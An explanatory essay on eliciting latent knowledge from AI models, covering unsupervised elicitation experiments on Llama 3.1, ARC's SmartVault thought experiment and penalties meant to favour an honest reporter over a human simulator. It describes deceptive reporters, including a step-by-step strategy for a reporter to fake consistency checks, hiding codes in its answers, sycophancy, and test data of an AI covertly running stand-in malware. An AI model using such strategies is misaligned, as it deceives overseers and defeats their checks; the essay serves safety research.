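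Each method received a model with only pre-training, a set of unlabelled examples of the task, and in some cases labelled examples of a much easier task. The methods had no information about distracting features, how many examples were true, or which ones had an answer. The models judged each statement without first writing out any reasoning. Most tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Tests on questions with no definite answer used the 70-billion-parameter version, and one test compared the two.

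| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model labels examples, and these labels go into the prompt for the next round. |
| CCS | A probe minimizes the CCS loss on the unlabelled examples. |
| PCA | A probe uses the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trains with labels on easy statements about which of two things is larger. |
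| Combined probe | A probe minimizes the CCS loss on the task together with an ordinary loss on the easy statements. |
| Ensemble weighted by consensus | A total of 128 or 256 probes add up their scores. A probe that disagrees with the running total on most examples counts in reverse. |
| Ensemble weighted by easy questions | The same number of probes add up their scores, with more weight for those that do well on the easy statements. |

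The ensembles used either random directions or PCA directions in order of how much the data vary along them. For comparison, the researchers tested a plain prompt, a prompt with random labels, a single random probe, and methods that had the correct labels.

### Combining many candidates

The first challenge tested the methods when another feature was more prominent than the truth. The researchers took school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy when the solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when its tense was changed. An alternative way of normalizing the activations, meant to remove such distractions, did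 not noticeably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA on the professor prompts.

A probe could detect the professor's answer, as it could Alice's stated opinion, without representing anyone's beliefs. Even so, the largest losses came from the distraction closest to human belief, which is a concern.

The other two datasets contained naturally occurring distractions. One had statements by politicians and other public figures, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and all except the PCA ensembles still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy. The second had comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

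The results on the political statements give some support to Burns's second and third hypotheses. PCA scores along different directions are uncorrelated on the training data, so a PCA ensemble resembles the list he had in mind. Accuracy was apparently on that list, even though political leaning was more prominent. But the same ensembles failed on the news comments, and no ensemble was reliable across the datasets.

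An ensemble is also a rather poor way to use such a list, because it blends the candidates instead of choosing one. In the version weighted by easy questions, probe $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(A_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

where $A_k$ is the chance that the probe ranks a true easy statement above a false one. Suppose one probe scores 0.9 and the other 127 do no better than guessing, at 0.5. The good probe's weight is then $e^4/(e^4 + 127) \approx 0.30$, so most of the weight goes to probes that know nothing. Weighting by consensus has the problem that Huben raised, since most of the candidates may be wrong. A more direct test of the hypotheses would score each probe on the list against the correct answers and check whether any of them did well.

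Labels for easy questions can't distinguish the model's belief from its prediction of human belief, because both fit the labels, as both fit the training data in the SmartVault example. Probes for the two would therefore receive about the same weight. The labels can still rule out probes for toxicity or punctuation, and they can show which side of a probe means "true".

### When nearly all the examples are safe

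The second challenge was a training set in which almost every example has the same answer. This is likely in practice, because someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. A search for features may then miss the one that matters, because it hardly varies.

On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did at least roughly as well when every training solution was incorrect as when half were correct. This is surprising because subtracting the averages should remove most of the information about truth in the first case. Both did much worse when every solution was correct.

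The other test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious ones, an AI system downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do another task. A method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

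The easy-to-hard probe avoided the imbalance because it was trained only on statements about which of two things is larger, not on the command sequences. Its score of 0.87 is impressive given that training, but we can't predict from one model how well it will do on another. The sequences also differed in ways unrelated to safety. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have detected the difference in authorship.

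### Confidence without an answer

For the third challenge, the researchers mixed the mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the political claims. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

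where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for the scores on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. If all the political scores sit exactly at the average mathematics score, the measure is 1. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5. If the averages are equal and the political scores spread half as widely, their variance is a quarter as large, and the measure is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8$.

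Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. But every method without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. If the averages are equal, this means $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ is more than two thirds of $\operatorname{Var}(G)$, so the scores on politics are spread at least 80% as widely as those on mathematics.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for these results in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which makes the difference between the averages large and the measure very low. For example, if both variances are 0.1 and the averages are 2 apart, the measure is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.05 + 1) \approx 0.05$. The researchers think this failure came partly from mixing two such different kinds of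 text. Other methods treated political claims like ordinary facts. Bootstrapped prompting labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

The second reason matters more for Burns's test, which treats confidence as a sign that a feature contains knowledge. Many people have firm views about a political claim, unlike a question that only a superhuman model could answer, so we should not expect a prediction of their beliefs to be 50/50. A method that marks every liberal answer as correct behaves like a probe for one group's opinion, and choosing the most confident candidate could select that probe.

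## Checking answers across many situations

Burns's tests cannot rule out a sincere, confident belief that is wrong, such as the staff's belief about the forged painting. In the SmartVault thought experiment, Christiano and colleagues considered a different check, which compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. This check requires more than consistency between a statement and its negation, since a prediction of human belief can easily be consistent in that way.

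A human simulator predicts what a person would believe about each input separately. Each answer is plausible on its own, but nothing makes the answers consistent with each other. A direct translator always describes the world as the predictor represents it, so its answers about different inputs should follow the same rules.

For example, two inputs might be almost identical, except that people can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a 2022 contest entry by Sam Marks that builds on a similar intuition. A robber puts a screen with a false picture of the room in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between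 two frames of the video. The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts, then suddenly changes its answer on the tenth.

To penalize such sudden changes, we need a measure of how similar two situations are. The distance between the predictor's activations is the obvious choice, but it could be misleading if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would change the activations only slightly while greatly changing the situation the sentence describes, so the direct translator's answers could change more suddenly than the human simulator's.

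### A suspicious correlation

In their most detailed example, Christiano and colleagues look for a pattern over many inputs. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across all inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some inputs include a harmless-looking action X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering given X at 49%. People may notice X, but they don't know what it does and still put the chance at 1%.

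The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and uses the person's beliefs only to explain it. Given X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees this thinks that tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore reports tampering with a probability of

$$P_{\text{AI}}(\text{looks safe} \mid X) \times P_H(\text{tampering} \mid X, \text{looks safe}) \approx 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

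and reports a safe diamond equally often. If tampering and a successful defence are independent, 10,000 runs that include X would give these reports on average:

| Reported events | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond stolen | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| No tampering, diamond safe | 51 | 2,463 |
| Tampering, diamond safe | 49 | 25 |
| No tampering, diamond stolen | 5,049 | 5,049 |
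| Correlation between tampering and a safe diamond | 0 | −0.32 |

The human simulator's answers include tampering in 2,488 runs and a safe diamond in 2,488. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about 619 runs, but they do so in only 25, because a person who has one explanation for the footage doesn't need the other.

The correlation appears because X makes the diamond look safe more often than people expect. If $r$ is the share of runs in which it looks safe, the covariance between the human simulator's two reports is about

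$$0.005r - (0.5r)^2$$

The correlation is zero when $r = 0.02$, the rate people expect, and negative when $r$ is higher. When $r$ is lower, it is positive, but in this example it never exceeds about 0.01, which would be hard to detect. The check therefore requires establishing whether to look for a positive or a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues would do this by counting the reporter's answers about four properties: whether X happened, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe.

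Two of their figures are not quite right. They put the chance that the diamond looks safe given X at 50%, the sum of 49% and 1%. Adding the two is correct only if the events never coincide, but they also treat the events as independent, which gives $1 - 0.51 \times 0.99 = 49.51\%$. They put the chance that the human simulator reports both events at 0.5%, which is the chance when the diamond looks safe. Over all runs with X, it is about 0.25%. Neither correction affects the argument.

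Christiano and colleagues also claim that whenever X makes the diamond look safe more often than people expect, the human simulator's correlation will be more negative than the direct translator's, even if tampering and a successful defence are not independent. This is wrong as stated. Suppose X makes tampering and a successful defence 25% likely each, and the two never happen together. The direct translator's correlation is then −0.33. If people still believe that the events are independent, the human simulator's is −0.32, so the check would slightly favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

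The example also assumes that the human simulator varies its answers in proportion to the person's probabilities. If it always reported a successful defence when the diamond looked safe, it would never report tampering and there would be no correlation to find, although people might still wonder why the vault had become so good at stopping robbers.

### A reporter that learns to look consistent

Checks like this might seem hard to pass dishonestly. If training compares random sets of inputs, a reporter has no information about which other answers its own must be consistent with, and there are a huge number of possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check a much wider class of claims by questioning two powerful provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Honest answers might then take less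 computation than false answers that are always consistent.

Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever checks people can apply. To pass the check on correlations, it would follow a procedure like this:

1. Run the human simulator to find out how probable a person would consider each possible story.
2. Look for properties X, Y and Z such that X is true of the current input and imitating a person would produce a suspicious correlation between Y and Z.
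3. Work out the direction of that correlation by finding out how people's expectations about cases with X are wrong.
4. Change the probabilities of the stories to push the correlation the other way, without changing the footage that they explain.
5. Repeat this for other properties until the reduction in the consistency penalty outweighs the cost of departing from human answers.

In the diamond example, the reporter could increase the runs in which it reports both tampering and a safe diamond from 25 to 837. It would reduce the runs in which it reports only tampering, and those in which it reports only a safe diamond, from 2,463 to 2,057 each. The correlation between the two reports would then be almost exactly zero. But the reporter would still describe the diamond as safe in 2,894 runs, although it is actually safe in only 100. People might find 837 coincidences odd and add a check for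 them, and the reporter would then have to adjust its answers again.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the third step might need only a model smaller than the predictor. Running a large enough predictor on several inputs that include X could take more computation than honest translation. Suppose the person's model of the world has size $N$, an intermediate model has size $2N$, and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$. The intermediate model includes a few facts that the person's model lacks, such as what X does to the memory. Where the two models differ, the person's is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the intermediate model to find the correlations it needs to hide. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take two millionths as much computation as one run of the predictor.

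This shows only that cheating could take little computation. The intermediate model can reveal only the human errors it can detect, and errors that only the full predictor can detect might still expose the reporter. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight and think some consistency check may well favour the direct translator.

Other entries in the contest had similar weaknesses. Abram Demski proposed slightly changing the predictor's state to reverse one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the rest of the computation, and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could check one part of the predictor's state for such a change, work out which imaginary situation it represents, and answer as a person would about that situation. Others suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree. According to the Alignment Research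 Center, this helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and human simulators may also agree with each other.

### Whether some false story always fits

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine what is true. They think people also need inductive biases to choose between consistent stories, such as the expectation that simple rules that have worked before will keep working. For example, "dropped objects fall" and "dropped objects fall until the end of next year" both fit everything seen so far.

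This is convincing for checks that use only logic. The annotators who did little better than chance on the blog posts in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* were perfectly consistent. But that was a weak test, because the only rule was that someone who chose post A over post B could not also choose B over A.

Richer kinds of consistency also depend on the model's prior expectations. Qiu and colleagues prove that maximizing the coherence of a set of answers is equivalent to finding the set with the shortest description. If a model gives one set of answers a joint probability of 1/32 and another 1/1,024, they take five and ten bits to describe, so maximizing coherence favors the first. A model with different starting probabilities could favor the second. Their worst-case guarantee of accuracy for learning from a few labels and many unlabelled questions is best when these starting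 probabilities are closest to the process that generates the right answers.

The argument is weaker for the checks in the SmartVault example, because these can include people's knowledge of the world, such as that objects usually stay where they are. This knowledge adds some inductive bias, so a false story might fail the checks, but it also brings in people's mistakes. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of runs with X, where people expect 1%, so a check that compared only these rates would penalize it. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to the approach.

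A false story might also survive only on questions that don't matter. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a reporter could make up events on the dark side of the moon without contradicting its other answers, and this would not harm the diamond. But when people think tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle whether it happened, so a reporter may be able to make up that answer too.

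Burns is more hopeful. He wants to find, without using labels, a set of properties that only the truth has in full. Besides consistency, these could include confidence on questions that people can't answer, or a simple representation in the activations. This wider set of properties could rule out everything but the truth even if Christiano and colleagues are right that consistency alone can't rule out every false story.

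How much several properties narrow down the candidates would depend on whether they rule out different things. If each property lets through 10% of false candidates, independently of the others, three of them together let through one in a thousand. But if the same 10% satisfy every property, even a hundred properties still let through one in ten. A coherent but mistaken view of the world would probably pass many consistency checks, so adding other kinds of property seems more promising than adding more of these checks. Canavan and colleagues did not test consistency properties more sophisticated than those of CCS and bootstrapped prompting, so the failures they found do not show how well more sophisticated ones would work.

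### Comparing the reasons for consistency

Even if both reporters pass every check, they may pass for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. The direct translator reads the two neurons, so its answers fit together because of that connection. The human simulator's answers fit together because it looks for a story that a person would find consistent, and because the footage has the regularities that people expect.

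Christiano and colleagues would therefore train a reporter together with an explanation of why its answers are consistent, and penalize the wrong kind of explanation. They could favour explanations that are simple, or ones that depend on the predictor's structure rather than the reporter's own reasoning. They also suggest treating the explanation as evidence that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts to the person's. If the odds of a correct match were one to a million beforehand, and a correct reporter were ten million times as likely as a random one to have such an explanation, the odds would become ten to one in favour. But if the reporter turned out to search for consistent stories, its consistency would no longer be much evidence, because such a search would produce consistent answers whether or not the match was correct.

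This approach might be hard to cheat, since a dishonest reporter's consistency would often come from its reasoning about what the training process expects. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about it than any other approach, but they called it vague and could not say exactly what counts as a reason for consistency. Running the system on many inputs and seeing that the answers fit together also counts as a reason, but it works equally well for honest and dishonest reporters. The approach needs a definition that excludes this kind of reason and shows whether the consistency comes from the predictor or the reporter. It also needs a practical way to find the reasons that meet this definition in a large network.

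The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) turned the idea into a test of whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, but still lacked an adequate notion of explanation. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet formalized a model doing well "for the wrong reasons" as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano still believes that explanations could help define training objectives in terms of what causes a regularity, but he has not developed this much recently because he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all.

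## Preferring the simpler, faster or earlier computation

A consistency check looks only at a reporter's answers, and a human simulator may learn to pass it. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered how a reporter arrives at its answers. A direct translator and a human simulator can agree on every training question and still be very different programs. If the human simulator is longer or slower, for example, training can penalize that:

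$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R$$

Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ penalizes wrong answers, $R$ measures length, time or some other property of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that property. Suppose both reporters answer perfectly, and $R$ is 50 for the direct translator and 80 for the human simulator. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their losses are 5 and 8, so training favours the direct translator. If the labels contain human mistakes that add 4 to the direct translator's loss, the losses become 9 and 8, and training favours the human simulator. Doubling $\lambda$ would give the direct translator the lower loss again, but a large $\lambda$ can also favour a reporter that achieves a low $R$ by answering badly.

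Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so the result depends only on $R$. They looked for an $R$ that is always higher for the human simulator and did not find one.

### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think the world works, while a direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. The translator seems like the shorter program, so $R$ could measure complexity, for instance as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need its model of people.

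But translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. Suppose we ask how many people are in a room. The rule for counting them may be short if the predictor represents solid bodies, but it may be much longer if the predictor represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, because the rule then has to describe a person in those terms. The human simulator stays the same length because it depends only on how people think. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic, but they expect other mismatches between concepts to have the same effect.

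### Comparing the costs in the Game of Life

They make the comparison more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns last, and some of these also move, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally.

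The predictor in this example tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts by imagining objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. If someone asks whether there is a glider at a certain place, the direct translator looks for the glider's exact pattern among the predictor's cells. The human simulator takes the counts from the predictor and works out which objects a person would infer. If some other group of cells changed the counts in the same way, the human simulator would wrongly report a glider.

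The direct translator has to store the pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues expect to grow more slowly. Suppose that for objects of $n$ cells the translator needs $n$ units of description and the human simulator needs $200 + 10\sqrt{n}$:

| Cells per object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
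|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 250 | Direct translator |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | Direct translator |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | Human simulator |

With these invented numbers, the order reverses at 400 cells. The order by computation time can reverse in the same way, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern, while Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger.

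These growth rates are assumptions, and the first could be too high. A large pattern made of repeated parts can have a short description, so a translator would not always need one unit per cell. But Christiano and colleagues claim only that the order can reverse.

### Computation time

A penalty on time has one advantage over a penalty on length. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to reason through the person's whole model, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. A larger predictor has inferred more, so the time saved by reusing its inferences may grow along with the time needed to translate them.

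Whether it grows enough depends on the training questions. If the human simulator can work out a person's answers quickly and exactly, it needs a fixed amount of computation, and translation from a large enough predictor will be slower. But people can't draw every possible conclusion from what they see. Someone who sees an encrypted message, for instance, can't work out what it says in any practical amount of time. On hard questions, a translator might therefore get more answers right for the same amount of computation. The questions have to be hard only for the human simulator, because if the predictor can't decrypt the message either, the question gives neither reporter an advantage.

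Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than a penalty on complexity, because they could not rule out a clever set of questions that makes translation worthwhile. They would also be satisfied if the best reporter used direct translation internally alongside other shortcuts, because it might be possible to learn the translation separately and leave out the shortcuts.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical, because the fastest way to answer a question is often to look up a memorized answer. Its example is learning to simulate balls bouncing in a box, where the balls in the training data only ever hit their close neighbours. A fast program would check only for those collisions and would fail once the balls mixed. Preventing such shortcuts requires penalizing complexity as well as time, and the complexity penalty may count against translation.

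We can see the conflict by setting $R = C + wT$, where $C$ is complexity, $T$ is time, and $w$ is the weight on time. The numbers are again invented, and the lowest penalty in each of the last three columns is in bold:

| Reporter | $C$ | $T$ | $w=10$ | $w=100$ | $w=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 100 | 11,000 | **20,000** | 10,010,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 500 | **6,000** | 51,000 | 50,001,000 |
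| Memorized answers | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,010 | 1,000,100 | **1,100,000** |

Values of $w$ between 22.5 and 10,000 select the direct translator, but developers would not know this range in advance. If the translator's complexity rose to a million, no value of $w$ would select it. *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests counting the logic gates in a circuit that does the reporter's work. This measures length and computation together, so developers would not have to choose a weight. Nobody has shown that it gives length and computation the right relative weight.

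### Answering before the footage is complete

The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it produces the footage. A direct translator can use these earlier results, but a human simulator seems to need the footage, since that is what people will see. This suggests a penalty on late information:

$$R = T_{\text{predictor}} + T_{\text{reporter}}$$

The first term is the time the predictor needs to compute whatever the reporter reads. The second is the reporter's own computing time. Without the second term, the reporter could keep the total low by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all the work itself.

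Suppose a robber puts a false picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later tears. The predictor infers the theft at step 40 of its computation and the tear at step 90. The direct translator can answer at step 40, but the human simulator cannot answer until step 90 because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

But the predictor can also work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is safe. A more careful robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody could ever tell, and take the diamond only after that has worked. At step 20, the predictor has inferred the tampering, so it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet inferred whether the theft will succeed. A reporter could therefore answer "safe" as soon as it is clear that the diamond is safe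 *or* that people will believe it is. This rule is faster than direct translation. If it ever saves time on the training data, where people's beliefs are correct, the penalty favours it.

Researchers can study a similar question in language models, whose layers give a rough order of computation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared plain questions with questions that included a user's wrong opinion. In a Llama model, the first ten layers did not strongly favour either answer. At around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the correct answer to the plain questions and the user's answer when the question included one. So it did not seem to settle on the correct answer early and replace it later. But the score measured which answer each layer favoured, so it could have missed knowledge stored in another form.

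A model can also begin to agree with a user well before the agreement appears in its output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model's activations distinguished the three most clearly at layer 18, but its next-word predictions were nearly identical until about layer 23. Reading from an early layer may therefore still pick up the model's agreement with a person.

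Neither experiment required the model to predict what someone would come to believe, so both are only loosely comparable to the vault. Avoiding the last layers may still help, as it did for Mallen and colleagues, but it can't guarantee the right reporter.

### Reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be nonsense in a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter for the number of predictors it fits:

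$$R = C_{\text{reporter}} + \log_2 N$$

$C_{\text{reporter}}$ is the reporter's length in bits, and $N$ is the number of predictors it works with. The sum is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and then pick out the actual predictor from those the reporter works with.

Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ possible predictors. A 400-bit translator that fits $2^{600}$ of them has a penalty of 400 + 600 = 1,000. A 100-bit human simulator that fits $2^{950}$ has a penalty of 100 + 950 = 1,050, so the penalty favors the translator even though it is four times as long.

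A human simulator could get around this by memorizing one predictor. Before each answer, it would make a few random checks and output nonsense if the predictor in use differed from the memorized one. It would then fit only one predictor, so $\log_2 N$ would be zero. In this example, memorizing the predictor takes 1,000 bits and brings the total to 1,100, so the trick doesn't help. But if the predictor could be described in only 50 bits, the total would be 150, and the simulator would be preferred to a 400-bit translator.

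A predictor can be easy to describe and still be hard to translate. The rules of the Game of Life take a few lines, but they apply to a grid of any size. A real predictor would also have to encode the world's starting state, including the fact that it contains people, which takes much more information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they consider the question open. They think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they expect to be the usual case.

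### Proposals from the 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its 2022 contest and awarded 32 prizes. Most explored ideas the center had already considered, but some used other differences between the two reporters.

One idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. If the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two cases.

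However, a reporter can vary its answers without making them more accurate. Suppose that people who saw the footage would think there was a 30% chance of tampering. A reporter could pick some digit from the predictor's state, report tampering if the digit is 7, 8 or 9, and otherwise report that all is well. It would be using the predictor's state as a random seed. If the real rate of tampering is 1%, the direct translator's answers carry about 0.08 bits of information each and the random answers carry about 0.88, so rewarding variation would favour the random answers.

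Another group of proposals required the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. Randomly chosen answers would be hard to use for this. But a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing or in answers that people can't check. Developers could require short, consistent answers, but the reporter might still encode information in its choice among stories that people find plausible.

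Natural language autoencoders, a more recent method, apply a similar idea to real networks. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains how they work. One language model describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$, and another tries to recover the activation from the text. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the recovered activation. This rewards a description for being informative, which is not quite the same as being true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour during training, but also contained more unsupported details. In tests by *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor preferred the true description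 of an activation to a description of a different one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four false claims, it preferred the true one only 56% to 64% of the time.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions revealed things such as hidden knowledge and silent fabrication. Every measure improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. The paper also introduced changes to the method that reduced false claims. These results show that useful descriptions can include inventions, but they don't show that the descriptions contain a hidden code.

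Some entrants wanted to stop a reporter from modelling people at all. They proposed checking whether the reporter's activations help another model predict human behaviour, or whether a small change would turn the reporter into a good predictor of people. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that nobody can reuse them. Even this scrambled simulator may be simpler than direct translation if direct translation is complex enough.

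Other entrants proposed having the predictor hand part of its work to a model of a person, rather than blocking such a model. The predictor would seemingly have to describe the situation accurately in human terms to get useful help, but it could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer running a calculation that the predictor needs. The model of a person would then do that calculation while trying to work out what happens in the room.

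Developers could also start with a simple predictor, for which translation may be the easiest option, and change the reporter as little as possible each time the predictor improves. This could fail if the predictor acquires a second way of representing the world, for instance by tracking gliders as well as cells. The reporter would then need to learn a second translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be easier. The resulting reporter could translate some facts honestly and imitate people on others.

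Another proposal was to train a reporter to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter might learn to imitate a judge who is only somewhat better than the last one in the series and still misses some tampering. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar approach that trains a language model under different qualities of oversight, then asks it for the answers that would suit an ideal evaluator.

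### Reusing the predictor's model of people

In most of these counterexamples, the human simulator contains its own model of people. But the predictor may already have one, and a reporter that shares the predictor's computation could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the two are trained together, yet they set the case aside. If developers prevented reuse, the reporter could still learn its own model of people, which might be simpler than translation. A method that also prevented this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably work about as well against reuse. They therefore regard a reporter that builds its own model as the harder problem, and also the more general one, since it can arise even if the predictor has no model of people.

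That is a sensible choice for someone looking for a method that always works, because translation might be more complex than any model of people. It suits language models less well, because they may already do much of the work of modelling people. Suppose a new model of people takes a million units of description, translation takes 10,000, and reading off a prediction about people that the language model has already made takes 1,000. A penalty on complexity would favour translation over the new model of people, but it would favour reading off the existing prediction most.

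Reuse also weakens the other penalties. If the model has already computed what an author believes, reading that belief takes little extra time. A reporter that reads it also depends on how this particular predictor represents people, so it works with fewer predictors. Christiano and colleagues point out that imitation constrains the human part of the predictor as well as translation does, so any advantage for translation has to come from the rest of the predictor. In a model trained mostly on human writing, the human part could be large.

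A linear probe is an extreme case because it is far too small to contain a model of people. It can read a human belief only if the network has already computed something that tracks that belief. For methods such as CCS, the whole problem is that the probe can reuse this computation.

Pre-training may also make translation easier, since a model that predicts reliable texts has to connect facts with words. Mallen and colleagues' experiments with Bob, which *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated on recurrent networks, suggest that a single direction can be enough to translate a model's knowledge fairly well. But the experiments used questions about familiar concepts, so they don't show how hard it would be to translate unfamiliar ones.

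### From possible failures to likely ones

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one person proposes a training method and another describes a predictor for which it would produce a bad reporter. The predictor has to be possible but not likely, so the Game of Life example shows that a complexity penalty can fail without showing how often it would fail in real networks. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the complexity of translation and imitation in real models of different sizes.

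The disorder inside real networks may affect the predictor size at which a method fails. Christiano and colleagues give the rough example of a method that works for tidy predictors with up to $10^9$ parameters, but for real ones with up to $10^{12}$. They do not expect the disorder to make an honest reporter easier to train overall.

They would still use these penalties if they had to make a powerful system safer at short notice. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Suppose each of five reporters has a 30% chance of being a direct translator. The chance of getting at least one is 83% if their chances are independent, but still 30% if all five succeed or fail together.

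A single warning of tampering would deserve attention even if the other four reporters gave none. A faulty reporter has most likely learned to imitate people, who would not have reported tampering they couldn't see. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from each other, because either reward could produce warnings when there was no tampering.

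## What training on human judgements can guarantee

When comparing reporters, Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed that people had labelled the training questions perfectly. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator gains by copying them, and the size of the gain depends on how predictable the mistakes are.

### How mistakes in the labels change the score

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 programs as safe or unsafe. Of these, 200 have a timing fault that appears only when two people use the program at once. The reviewers label 180 of those 200 safe and label every other program correctly. The model recognizes the fault and knows that reviewers usually miss it.

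| Reporter | Answer on the 200 faulty programs | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | Unsafe | 98.2% | 100% |
| Human simulator | Safe | 99.8% | 98.0% |

Training rewards only agreement with the labels, so it favours the human simulator. More labels from the same reviewers would not help, because the honest reporter would still lose points on the kind of program they mislabel.

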